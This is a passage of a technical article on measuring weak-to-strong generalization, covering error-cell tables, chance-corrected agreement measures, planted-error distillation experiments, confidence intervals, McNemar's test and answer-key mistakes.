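Averaging PGRs makes this worse. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* computes a PGR for each of several supervisors and takes the mean, which is reasonable when the gaps between supervisor and ceiling are all large. But if the supervisor, student and ceiling model score 70%, 80% and 90% on one task and 80%, 78% and 81% on another, the PGRs are 0.5 and −2, with a mean of −0.75. Averaging the accuracies first gives 75%, 79% and 85.5%, and a PGR of 0.38. The sign of the result depends on whether the averaging is done before or after computing PGR, which a paper may not mention. Taking medians,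 as Burns and colleagues do, stops one extreme ratio from dominating. EleutherAI's *weak to strong* leaves some extremely low PGRs off a graph of its probe experiments.

Averages can mislead even when every gap is large, because they may combine a task on which the student copies heavily with one on which it breaks many right answers. In this invented example, the supervisor scores 70% on both tasks:

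| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student accuracy | 74% | 78% | 76% |
| Agreement | 96% | 60% | 78% |
| Corrected errors (C) | 4% | 24% | 14% |
| New errors (N) | 0% | 16% | 8% |
| Repeated errors (R) | 26% | 6% | 16% |
| Correction rate | 13% | 80% | 47% |

The average column is correct, and it shows the student correcting about half of its supervisor's errors while making a moderate number of new ones. But the student doesn't behave this way on either task. On the first, it inherits almost all of the supervisor's errors and barely improves on the weak labels. On the second, it overrules the supervisor very often. A researcher who wanted to improve the method would need a different remedy for each task.

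### When one number is enough

For a fixed supervisor and ceiling model, PGR rises linearly with the student's accuracy, so it ranks students the same way accuracy does. If all errors are equally harmful, this is also their ranking by total harm, and sorting the errors would not change which student is best.

Wen and colleagues' automated search fits this description fairly well, since such a search needs a single number to maximize. The researchers also chose their two models partly because the gap between them was substantial, which avoids the unstable ratios. Another advantage of PGR is that it accounts for the ceiling. The four cells do not show how many of the supervisor's errors the strong model could have corrected with perfect labels, and a correction rate of 30% might be poor on one task and close to the best possible on another.

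The ranking changes as soon as new and repeated errors have different costs. Let a repeated error cost 1 and a new error cost *w*. The total costs for the three students are:

X: 200

Y: 100 + 100*w*

Z: 50 + 150*w*

At *w* = 1, all three students have a weighted error total of 200. If a new error counts twice as much as a repeated one, the totals are 200, 300 and 350, and X is best. If it counts half as much, they are 200, 150 and 125, and Z is best. So these students have the same PGR, but their weighted totals are equal only when new and repeated errors count equally.

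New errors do more harm when people already rely on the supervisor's right answers. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) study people who make decisions after seeing an AI system's output and who learn from experience when to trust it. An update can make the system more accurate but still hurt the team's performance by introducing errors where users have learned to trust the system. The researchers propose retraining with a penalty on new errors. The same problem would arise if a student replaced its supervisor in such a team.

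Repeated errors do more harm when the supervisor, or someone with the same blind spots, checks the student's work, because they may catch new errors but will approve repeated ones.

The harm an error does can also depend on the type of question. Suppose a student decides which requests a chatbot should refuse. If it corrects 60 needless refusals and newly approves 10 dangerous requests, its net gain is 50 and its PGR goes up. There is some evidence that gains and losses differ in kind. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify GPT-5.4's errors on MMLU-Pro, calculation mistakes made up 62% of the errors that irrelevant text introduced but only 37% of those it removed.

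When it is important not to lose correct answers, one option is to limit those losses and maximise something else within that limit. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) does this for a model that learns to decline unanswerable questions, setting the threshold for declining according to how many originally correct answers the model would lose on held-out data. For weakly supervised students, the equivalent would be to pick the most accurate student with a new-error rate below, say, 5%. Of the three students above, only X would qualify.

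PGR would also miss any improvement that reduces new errors without raising accuracy. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies image classifiers that gain new categories at each update. The added categories crowd the old ones, so a slight shift in the boundary between two categories can turn a confident right answer into a wrong one. The paper's method reduces these errors while maintaining or improving accuracy. Where accuracy stays level, PGR would not show the benefit, because it combines the cells that changed.

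### A minimal table for reporting

A paper can avoid nearly all of these ambiguities with about ten numbers per task. One of them comes from *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), which defines the *negative flip impact* as the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make. For a student, this is N/(N + R + D). The paper introduces it because the negative flip rate can never exceed the new model's error rate, which makes flip rates hard to compare between models of different accuracy. It is 0% for X, 50% for Y and 75% for Z. Filled in for Y, the table would be:

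| Quantity | Formula | Student Y |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | | 1,000 |
| Possible answers per question | | 2 |
| Ceiling accuracy | | 90% |
| Kept | K | 600 |
| Corrected errors | C | 200 |
| New errors | N | 100 |
| Repeated errors | R | 100 |
| Differently wrong | D | 0 |
| Correction rate | C / (C + R + D) | 67% |
| New-error rate | N / (K + N) | 14% |
| Negative flip impact | N / (N + R + D) | 50% |

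Weak accuracy, student accuracy, agreement and PGR can all be calculated from these rows, so printing them as well is a convenience. The cells should hold counts rather than rounded percentages, since readers can convert counts to rates. Each task needs its own column, as does any class of question where mistakes are especially serious. A paper can also include an average column, provided it averages the cells and leaves readers to compute PGR from the result.

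## Tasks with more than two possible answers

Student Y had no differently wrong answers because its test consisted of yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer each. A four-option question has three, so a student and its supervisor can choose different wrong answers.

Converting multiple-choice questions into yes/no items, as Burns and colleagues did, hides the difference between repeating the supervisor's wrong answer and choosing another wrong one. Suppose a question has four options and A is right, but the supervisor picks B and the student picks C. If each model says "yes" only to the option it picked, both wrongly reject A, which counts as a repeated error. The student corrects the supervisor's error on B and makes a new error on C, and both models rightly reject D. This one question therefore adds an item to each of the four cells.

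### Splitting the shared errors

Take a test of 1,000 four-option questions with these results:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Kept (K) | 640 |
| New errors (N) | 60 |
| Corrected errors (C) | 100 |
| Repeated errors (R) | 120 |
| Differently wrong (D) | 80 |

The supervisor scores 70% and the student 74%, and both fail on 200 questions. They give the same wrong answer on 120 of those questions and different wrong answers on the other 80. The imitation rate is therefore 120 of the supervisor's 300 errors, or 40%, which is an upper limit on inheritance. Counting all 200 shared failures as inherited would raise the rate to 67%.

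Published scores aren't enough to calculate the split. With more than two answers, the two accuracies and the agreement add up to 2K + 1 − D, so the formulas for rebuilding a yes/no table underestimate K by D/2 and overestimate C, N and R by D/2 each. In the example, they would give 600 kept answers, 140 corrected errors, 100 new errors and 160 repeated errors, which are all plausible but wrong.

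### How often wrong answers match by chance

The two models gave the same wrong answer on 120 of the 200 questions that both got wrong, so the *match rate*, R/(R + D), is 60%. Whether that is high depends on how often two models would match if they picked their wrong answers independently.

If a question has *k* options and the wrong ones are equally attractive, two models that both get it wrong have a 1/(*k* − 1) chance of picking the same wrong option, which is one in three for four options. When questions differ in their number of options, the baseline is the average of 1/(*k* − 1) over the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared actual match rates with this baseline on two public leaderboards. On Helm, where 71 models answered four-option questions, pairs of models matched on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, against a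 baseline of 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the match rate was 42.3% against a baseline of 12.7%.

Wrong options are rarely equally attractive, though. Suppose that on every question one of the three wrong options draws 80% of the wrong answers and the others draw 10% each. Two models choosing independently would then match with probability

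0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66

For the 200 shared errors in the example, this baseline predicts 132 matches, whereas equally attractive options would produce about 67. The 120 observed matches could look like strong evidence of imitation when compared with 67, but like no evidence when compared with 132.

The Helm average is ambiguous in the same way, because independent choices would produce a match rate of about 59% if three quarters of the wrong answers to each question went to one option. Popular wrong options probably don't fully explain the average, since Kim and colleagues found higher match rates for models from the same company or with the same architecture. They also found that more accurate models matched more often, even after allowing for company and architecture. A match rate can therefore rise as models improve, even if neither model learned from the other.

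One can estimate the pull of popular wrong options from other models' answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had 38 models answer each benchmark question five times. Their baseline for a pair of models was how often two wrong answers from the other 36 models agreed on each question. For a student and its supervisor, the baseline should use only models that never trained on the supervisor's labels. Otherwise it would include some of the imitation it is meant to separate out.

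Tieman and Markou use this baseline in a broader measure. They divide the matching wrong answers by all cases where at least one model was wrong, or R/(1 − K) in the table's terms. A pair can score above chance on this measure because the models pick the same wrong options or merely because they fail on the same questions. In the example, both models fail on 20% of the questions, but they would both fail on only 7.8% if their failures were unrelated. Comparing R/(R + D) directly with the baseline is a cleaner test of whether a student picks its supervisor's wrong answers unusually often.

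When nearly every model chooses an answer marked wrong, that answer may be correct. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines questions from MMLU-Pro that all 37 tested models answered incorrectly. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same option. The paper traces six of these cases to a mistaken answer key or a question with several correct options.

### Error consistency and CAPA

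Some papers summarize how alike two models' errors are in a single number. The best-known one comes from Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, who wanted to know whether image classifiers and people fail on the same pictures. Their measure, *error consistency*, starts from the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, and compares it with the share expected from their accuracies alone:

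Observed = K + R + D

Expected = weak accuracy × student accuracy + weak error × student error

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Kappa (κ) is the usual symbol for agreement corrected for chance. A value of 0 means that the two models are right or wrong together as often as they would be if each kept its accuracy but got a random selection of questions right. Positive values mean that this happens more often, and negative values mean that it happens less often. In the example, the observed share is 0.84 and the expected share is 0.596, so κ = 0.244/0.404 = 0.60.

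The correction for chance agreement is necessary because two accurate models will often agree even if their errors are independent. If each is 90% accurate, both will be right on 81% of the questions. The name "error consistency" is a little misleading because the measure also counts questions both models got right. Geirhos and colleagues kept it because people and classifiers are often highly accurate, which makes their few errors the most informative cases.

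Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which also relates model similarity to the gains from weak-to-strong training, fixes this with *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement*, or CAPA. In its simplest form, CAPA uses the same formula for κ with two changes:

Observed = K + R

Expected = weak accuracy × student accuracy + weak error × student error × average of 1/(*k* − 1)

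For the example, this gives an observed agreement of 0.76 and an expected agreement of 0.544, so κ = 0.47. This is lower than the error consistency of 0.60 because the 80 questions with two different wrong answers now count as disagreements. With two possible answers, D is zero and *k* − 1 is one, so the two measures are identical.

The full version of CAPA uses the models' probabilities instead of their chosen answers. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products, which gives the chance that answers drawn from the two models would match. The expected share uses each model's average probability for the right option instead of its accuracy. With this version, two models that give "yes" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 no longer count as completely disagreeing.

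However, the probabilistic version is poorly suited to detecting imitation, because it can score an exact imitator well below 1. Suppose a supervisor gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.8 on every yes/no question and is right on 70% of them. A student that reproduced those probabilities exactly would always choose the same answer as the supervisor, so its error consistency would be 1. Its CAPA would be only 0.32, because two answers drawn at random from the same 80/20 distribution match just 68% of the time. The simple version is also easier to compare with a table of right and wrong answers.

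CAPA also assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. It can't estimate their popularity from how often models choose each letter, because option B on one question is unrelated to option B on the next. Popular wrong options therefore raise CAPA. With the accuracies in the example and the 80/10/10 split from earlier, two independent models would have a CAPA of about 0.06 instead of 0. Differences in difficulty can also raise both measures, since many models get hard questions wrong for separate reasons.

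Both measures are symmetric between student and supervisor. Exchanging the two swaps C with N and leaves κ unchanged, so a student that gained ten points on its supervisor could have the same κ as one that lost ten. The possible range also depends on the accuracies. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that error consistency can take every value from −1 to 1 only if the two accuracies are equal, and that it is undefined if both models are perfect. Student X from the earlier comparison kept all of its supervisor's right answers, yet its error consistency is 0.74, the highest possible for a student with 80% accuracy and a supervisor with 70%. Y and Z have values of 0.21 and −0.05.

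Error consistency and the two accuracies determine K, C, N and the sum R + D. Adding the simple form of CAPA and the number of options per question gives the agreement, which separates R from D. Readers can therefore work out the whole table from a paper that reports all of these values.

### Matching long answers

When a model writes its own answer instead of choosing an option, there is no list of wrong answers to count. If the answer ends in a number or a short phrase, researchers can compare just that part, after converting equivalent forms such as "0.5" and "1/2" to the same format. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* recommends setting the probability that two wrong answers match by chance to zero in this case, because the number of possible answers is unlimited. This is reasonable if wrong answers are random strings, but less so for a mathematics problem with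 a well-known trap, where many models may arrive at the same wrong number.

Comparing final answers can also misclassify the error. Suppose a shop reduces a price of 200 by 10% and then by another 10%. The right answer is 162. A supervisor that adds the percentages takes off 20% and gets 160. If its student also adds the percentages but miscalculates 20% of 200 as 30, it gets 170. Because the two final answers differ, this question goes in D, although the student repeated the supervisor's faulty step. The reverse can happen when two unrelated mistakes lead to the same number.

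Comparing the faulty steps would settle such cases, but someone has to find those steps first. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* leaves open how to measure similarity for text and reasoning in general. One way around this problem is to plant a known error in the teacher and look for it in the student.

### Planting an error in the teacher

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, did this for *distillation*, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher. The roles are the reverse of those in weak supervision, but the counting problem is the same. The models received eight items with IDs and had to return a list that scored every item. The researchers trained the teachers on data in which 20% of the lists stopped after the seventh item. The teachers ended their lists early in 19–22% of their answers to new prompts, while the students, before distillation,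 did so in at most one of 808 answers.

In this kind of distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies a training signal for each *token*, a word or piece of a word. The researchers compared two training objectives based on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Under *forward KL*, the student learns to predict the tokens the teacher would choose at each point in the student's text. Under *reverse KL*, the student samples a token, and the signal is how much more probability the teacher assigns to that token than the student does.

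After 42 training steps, the difference was stark. The last two columns show the rise in the share of answers containing the planted error, in percentage points:

| Student | Teacher's error rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.4% | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8% | 19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 22.0% | 19.7 | under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.0% | 16.4 | 0 |
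| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | 14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.8% | 23.4 | 0 |

The increase under forward KL is good evidence of inheritance, because the students almost never made this error beforehand and the researchers had deliberately put it in the teachers. The increase does not show that student and teacher failed on the same prompts, since Li and colleagues compared error rates rather than individual answers.

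Their explanation is that a reverse-KL update to a token is proportional to the probability that the student already gives it. Let the teacher make the error with probability *q* and the student with probability *p*. In a simplified model with one decision, the student's log-odds of making the error, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), change at these rates:

Forward KL: 2η(*q* − *p*)

Reverse KL: 2η*p*(1 − *p*)(log-odds of *q* − log-odds of *p*)

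Here η is the learning rate. With *q* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.0007, the push per visit to the decision is about 0.4η under forward KL and 0.008η under reverse KL, roughly fifty times smaller. Li and colleagues tested this by enlarging the reverse-KL update to the size of the forward-KL one, only at the point where the list could end early. The students then acquired the error in every run, on both pairs of models. The formula does not predict the speed of learning well, and Li and colleagues do not claim that it does.

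Reverse KL delayed the error but did not reliably prevent it. After 210 training steps, three of eight runs of the Qwen3 student made the error about as often as the teacher. Students that already made it occasionally also picked it up quickly. One student's error rate started at 1.3% and rose by 19.8 points in 42 steps. Finding no repeated errors after a short run therefore does not rule them out in a longer one.

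The method of generating test answers mattered too. On Qwen3, forward-KL students almost always produced a valid list when they took the most likely token at each step, but more than one in ten of their randomly sampled answers contained the planted error. A table built from one most-likely answer per question would have missed the error. Tieman and Markou's procedure suggests a remedy, which is to sample several answers from each model and compare every pair across the two models. Five answers from each give 25 comparisons per question, each of which can go into a cell of the table.

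Two further tests show how much R depends on the definition of "the same error". In one, a teacher replaced the seventh item's ID with a fixed, invented ID in 18.5% of its answers. Students trained with forward KL never produced that ID in 2,400 answers, but in 12.3% of them they wrote another ID that belonged to no item. In the other test, the teacher sometimes added a fixed sentence after a database query, although the instructions asked for the query alone. Forward-KL students kept writing after the query in 25.2% of the relevant answers, compared with the teacher's 14.4%, but none used the teacher's sentence. An exact text comparison would count none of these as repeated errors. It would classify each as new if the teacher had answered that prompt correctly, and as differently wrong otherwise. Yet the students had clearly learned from their teachers to depart from real IDs and to continue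 after the query. Li and colleagues could recognise this because they knew which decision they had altered.

### Separating mistakes from their consequences

Without a planted error, someone must read the solutions and decide which steps are wrong. One slip near the beginning can make every later line wrong, so counting wrong lines would greatly exaggerate the number of errors. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a grading scheme that deals with this. A teacher model reads a student's mathematical solution, divided into numbered paragraphs, and lists the errors it finds. A second model, Qwen3-8B, sees the correct final answer and gives each listed error one of four labels:

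- *New error:* the step contains a mistake of its own and would be wrong even if everything before it were right.
- *Propagated:* the reasoning is valid, but it uses a wrong result from an earlier step.
- *Restatement:* the step repeats an earlier wrong result without new reasoning.
- *Not an error:* the step is correct.

"New" here means new within one solution. It does not depend on whether a weak supervisor got the question right, so these labels do not correspond to the cell N.

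In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, the teacher picks up the student's errors. The researchers cut off incorrect student solutions at various points and had the teacher finish them, using problems the teacher could solve at least half the time on its own. When the teacher started from scratch, 82% of its answers were correct and 1% matched the student's wrong answer. When it continued from the latest cut, 29% were correct and 35% matched the student's wrong answer, accounting for half of the teacher's failures. The teacher was following the faulty text in front of it and had not been trained on the student's answers. A similar confusion could arise in a weak-to-strong test if the student saw the supervisor's solution before writing its own.

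To apply the scheme to a weak supervisor and its student, one would have both models solve each problem separately, grade the two solutions, and compare only the steps that contain a mistake of their own. In the shop example, the two solutions would share the mistake of adding the percentages, and the student's miscalculation would be a separate mistake.

The grading can be wrong. The judge accepted between 73% and 81% of the errors that the teacher listed, depending on how often the teacher could still reach the right answer. Those percentages don't measure how many real errors the teacher overlooked, and the judge is a language model whose labels may differ from a person's. An overlooked mistake could make a repeated error look like a different one, so it would be sensible to have people grade a sample of solutions before relying on the split between R and D.

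## Sampling error and wrong answer keys

Every rate in the table is an estimate, because another set of similar questions would have produced somewhat different counts. A longer test reduces this sampling error, but it does not fix mistakes in the answer key, which put questions in the wrong cells.

### How precise each rate is

The correction rate depends only on the questions that the weak supervisor got wrong. If the student corrects 100 of 300 weak errors, the rate is 33%, with a standard error of

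√(0.333 × 0.667 / 300) = 0.027

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the rate is 33% plus or minus about 5 points. The margin would be the same whether the test had 1,000 questions or 10,000, as long as 300 of them were weak errors.

A more accurate supervisor makes fewer errors, which widens the margin. Here the student corrects a third of the weak errors on a test of 1,000 questions:

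| Weak accuracy | Weak errors | Corrected | 95% margin | Test questions needed for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 100 | ±5.3 points | about 1,140 |
| 85% | 150 | 50 | ±7.5 points | about 2,280 |
| 97% | 30 | 10 | ±16.9 points | about 11,400 |

The denominator of the new-error rate is the number of questions the supervisor answered correctly, which is usually large. A new-error rate of 5% has a margin of error of 1.6 points in the first row and 1.4 in the last. The same test can therefore give a precise rate for new errors and a very imprecise one for corrected errors.

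The simple formula also breaks down when there are few weak errors. If a student corrects none of 20, it gives 0% plus or minus 0. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked such intervals on simulated test results, and found that with 100 questions the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the *Wilson score interval*. For a proportion *p* of *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96, it is

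[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives 0% to 16% for a student that corrects none of 20 errors, and 19% to 51% for one that corrects 10 of 30.

Neither formula covers quantities that combine several cells in other ways, such as error consistency. Bowyer and colleagues describe a method for four-cell tables that works here too. It adds 1 to each count and uses the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that add up to 1. It then draws a few thousand sets, calculates the quantity for each, and reports the middle 95% of the values.

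### McNemar's test

Whether the student is more accurate than its supervisor depends on C − N. *McNemar's test* asks whether this difference could easily be due to chance. With C and N as counts, the statistic is

χ² = (C − N)² / (C + N)

If the two models were equally accurate, each question that only one of them got right would be like a fair coin toss between them. In *m* tosses, the difference between heads and tails is typically about √*m*, so χ² is typically around 1. Suppose a student corrects 40 errors and adds 25 new ones. Then χ² = 15²/65 = 3.46. Equally accurate models would show a gap at least this large about 6% of the time (p ≈ 0.06), so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for significance.

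Repeated errors do not appear in the formula. This student's correction rate is 80% if it repeated 10 of the supervisor's 50 errors and 9% if it repeated 400 of 440, but the test gives 3.46 in both cases. It also gives 0 whenever C equals N, even if the two models disagree on hundreds of questions.

In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs and no true difference. At a 5% threshold, the formula above never gave false positives more than 5.4% of the time. The exact version, which uses coin-toss probabilities directly, and the "continuity-corrected" version, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, had average false positive rates of only about 2%, so they miss real differences too often. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both and recommend the *mid-p*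 version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Its false positive rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. For 40 against 25, the mid-p value is 0.064, while the exact and corrected versions both give 0.082.

Recent work on language models often uses the versions they advise against. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) applies the continuity correction. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the exact version with an example of 8 corrected errors ("fixes") and 1 new error (a "break"). The exact p-value for that split is 0.039, and the mid-p value is 0.021.

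A confidence interval for the net gain is more informative than a p-value alone. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating it from the difference between the two models on each question. Suppose the 40 corrected and 25 new errors come from a test of 1,000 questions on which the supervisor scores 70%. The standard error of the net gain is

√(C + N − (C − N)²/1,000) / 1,000 = 0.008

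The gain is therefore 1.5 points plus or minus 1.6. Treating the two accuracies as results from separate tests would give a margin of 4.0 points, because it ignores how often both models get the same question right or wrong. By Miller's sample-size formula, a test would need about 2,260 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size at the 5% level.

### Comparing two training methods

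Suppose researchers train two students on the same supervisor's labels, using different methods. Student A corrects 100 of the 300 weak errors and student B corrects 120. Their intervals, 28% to 39% and 34% to 46%, overlap, but that does not settle whether B is better. The *paired bootstrap* compares them directly:

1. Put the supervisor's answer, both students' answers and the true answer to each question in one row.
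2. Draw as many rows as the test has, at random and with replacement, so that some questions appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Rebuild both tables from these rows and subtract A's correction rate from B's.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The margin of error on the difference between the two students depends on how many corrections they share. If both correct the same 90 questions, A corrects 10 others and B corrects 30 others, the difference is 6.7 points plus or minus about 4. If they share only 40 corrections, the margin is nearly 8 points and the interval includes zero. A reader can't tell these cases apart from separately published rates.

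With one student, the same procedure gives an interval for any rate in the table. Researchers can also use McNemar's test to compare the two students on the weak supervisor's errors alone. If B alone corrects 30 of these errors and A alone corrects 10, χ² is 20²/40 = 10 and p is about 0.002. On yes/no questions, this comparison tests whether one method leads to fewer repeated errors.

The bootstrap has the same weakness as the simple formula when counts are small. If a student corrects none of 20 weak errors, every resample also contains no corrections, so the interval has zero width. None of these intervals includes variation between training runs, which researchers can measure only by training each student more than once.

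### Related questions and pooled tasks

So far the calculations have treated every question as independent. But a student that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong. Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error three times as large on DROP, a reading test, but only 1.1 times as large on another, RACE-H. The bootstrap can account for this by drawing whole passages, with all their questions, instead of single questions. Yes/no items made from one multiple-choice question should also be drawn together, as should repeated answers to one question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with paraphrases of a question. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

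When researchers pool several tasks, they should choose what to resample based on what they want to claim. They can draw questions within each task, keeping every task in every resample, if the claim is only about these particular tasks, but they need to draw whole tasks if it is about tasks of this kind in general. In the earlier invented example, the student corrected 13% of the weak errors on one task and 80% on the other. Drawing questions within each task would give a fairly narrow interval around the average of 47%, while drawing whole tasks would give an interval from 13% to 80%.

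Even that wide interval would be unreliable, because two tasks give very little information about how much tasks vary. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how often such intervals contain the true accuracy. On mathematics problems generated from templates, nominal 95% intervals from resampling whole templates contained it 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. On programming tasks grouped by software repository, coverage was 53% with two repositories and zero with one. Burns and colleagues' 22 language datasets would probably be enough for this method to work tolerably well. With two or three tasks, reporting each one separately is better.

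If earlier results are available, Qiu uses them to estimate ρ, the correlation between outcomes from the same source. Qiu then multiplies the ordinary margin by √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *m* is the number of questions per source. For the correction rate, *m* counts only weak errors. If the 300 weak errors came from 60 passages, with five from each, and ρ were 0.3, the margin would grow from 5.3 points to 7.9.

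Testing tasks separately also produces false positives. Running McNemar's test on each of 22 tasks at the 5% level should give about one significant result even if no student differs from its supervisor. The Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which includes most of the methods described here, adjusts for this with Holm's procedure, requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. With this adjustment, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant in the published scores of nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU.

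### What a wrong answer key does to the cells

On a yes/no question, a wrong key entry reverses the verdict on both models. A kept answer then counts as a repeated error and a repeated error as a kept answer, while corrected and new errors also change places. If a share *e* of the entries is wrong, and the mistakes are unrelated to the models' answers, the observed cells are:

Observed K = (1 − *e*)K + *e*R

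Observed R = (1 − *e*)R + *e*K

Observed C = (1 − *e*)C + *e*N

Observed N = (1 − *e*)N + *e*C

With 5% of the entries flipped, a table could change like this:

| Cell | True share | Observed share | Observed cell with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept (K) | 75% | 71.75% | 0.7% |
| Corrected errors (C) | 10% | 9.75% | 2.6% |
| New errors (N) | 5% | 5.25% | 9.5% |
| Repeated errors (R) | 10% | 13.25% | 28% |

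The true correction rate is 10/20 = 50%, but the measured rate is 9.75/23 = 42%. On a test of 10,000 questions, the 95% interval would be about 40% to 44%, which is narrow but excludes the true rate.

The observed R exceeds the true R by *e*(K − R). This excess is largest when both models are accurate, because nearly all the wrong entries then fall on questions that both got right, and the false repeated errors they create can outnumber the few real ones. Suppose K is 96%, C is 2%, and N and R are 1% each. With the same 5% of wrong entries, R appears to be 5.75%, and a true correction rate of 67% appears to be 25%. More than four fifths of the apparent repeated errors would come from mistakes in the key.

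PGR would not reveal the problem, because it divides one difference between accuracies by another, and random flips in the answer key shrink both differences by the same factor, 1 − 2*e*. Agreement does not use the key. Both scores can therefore be accurate even when the correction rate is badly wrong.

If *e* is known, the formulas can be reversed:

True R = [(1 − *e*) × observed R − *e* × observed K] / (1 − 2*e*)

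The same formula gives C, with observed C and N in place of R and K. The result is sensitive to *e*. For the table above, the correction rate is 46.5% if we assume *e* is 3% instead of 5%, and 54.4% if we assume it is 7%.

A 5% error rate is realistic for some datasets. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used datasets, with 2.9% wrong in IMDB film reviews and 5.8% in ImageNet. However, they found that most of these mistakes were systematic rather than random, and that larger models reproduced them more often than smaller ones.

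Systematic mistakes in the key can bias the table in the opposite direction. If the supervisor and the student both give the key's wrong answer, a repeated error counts as a kept answer. If only the student gives it, a new error counts as a correction. Both cases inflate the observed correction rate, so the true rate may be lower.

### Checking the table

The most direct check is to have people re-annotate a sample of questions from every cell, without seeing the key, the models' answers or which cell each question came from. Re-annotating only the repeated errors would find right answers that the key marks as wrong, but would miss real repeated errors that the key marks as right and that were therefore counted as kept answers.

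The largest cell, the kept answers, needs the largest sample. With the random flips in the table above, checking 50 of the repeated errors would turn up about 14 wrong key entries, while checking 50 of the kept answers would probably turn up none. Finding none in 50 would still be compatible with key mistakes in up to 7% of the kept answers, or 5% of the whole test.

Annotators make mistakes too. Northcutt and colleagues asked five people about each label that their software had flagged, and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three supported it. About half of the flagged labels were wrong by this standard, but even unanimous corrections were sometimes wrong. Labelling is harder when there is no existing key to start from.

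Giving counts beside rates, such as "33% (100 of 300)", also lets readers calculate a Wilson interval or run McNemar's test. If the questions come in groups, the number of groups belongs there too.

Fixing the threshold in advance also keeps the intervals and p-values valid, because they assume a single analysis. If a researcher tries five thresholds and reports the one with the highest correction rate, that rate is partly due to luck, and the interval will not reflect this. Waiting to see the results before deciding whether to drop ambiguous questions, or which version of McNemar's test to use, causes the same problem. Fagerland and colleagues give a medical example with 16 changes in one direction and 6 in the other, where the plain version of the test gives p = 0.033 and the exact version gives p = 0.053.

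## Using control models to find what the weak labels caused

Even a perfect answer key and a very large test cannot show why a student repeated its supervisor's error. The student may have learned it from the weak labels. But the strong model might fail the question whatever labels it trained on, or the error might occur only in this training run.

It matters which errors the weak labels caused, because better weak labels would remove those errors but not the others.

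*Trust Functions* reports that, according to recent theory, students fall short of ceiling models partly because they inherit their teachers' systematic mistakes, unless the structure of the data allows correction. To test this claim, we need control models that show how the same strong model would have answered without the weak labels. Counting repeated errors doesn't show this, and neither does studying the supervisors more closely. In the linear setting that Li and Cai analyse, a whole range of student errors is possible even when we know exactly how much two supervisors' errors overlap.

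### What each control rules out

The first control is the ceiling model, which is trained on true labels, ideally with the student's own examples and settings. If it also gets the question wrong, true labels would probably not have helped the student, so there is little reason to attribute the error to the weak labels. A mistake in the answer key could also make both models appear wrong.

The strong model before finetuning is a second control. If it already gave the wrong answer, the weak labels did not introduce the error. This control is harder to set up because a model without any training on the task may not answer in a usable form. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures the model's initial accuracy with a small yes/no classifier trained on top of it. A poor classifier or prompt can make the model seem to lack knowledge that it has.

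Finally, researchers can repeat the training with a different *seed*, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. If a second student trained on the same weak labels gets the question right, the first student's error was at least partly due to chance. Training a second ceiling model also shows how many errors the strong model makes by chance when all its labels are true.

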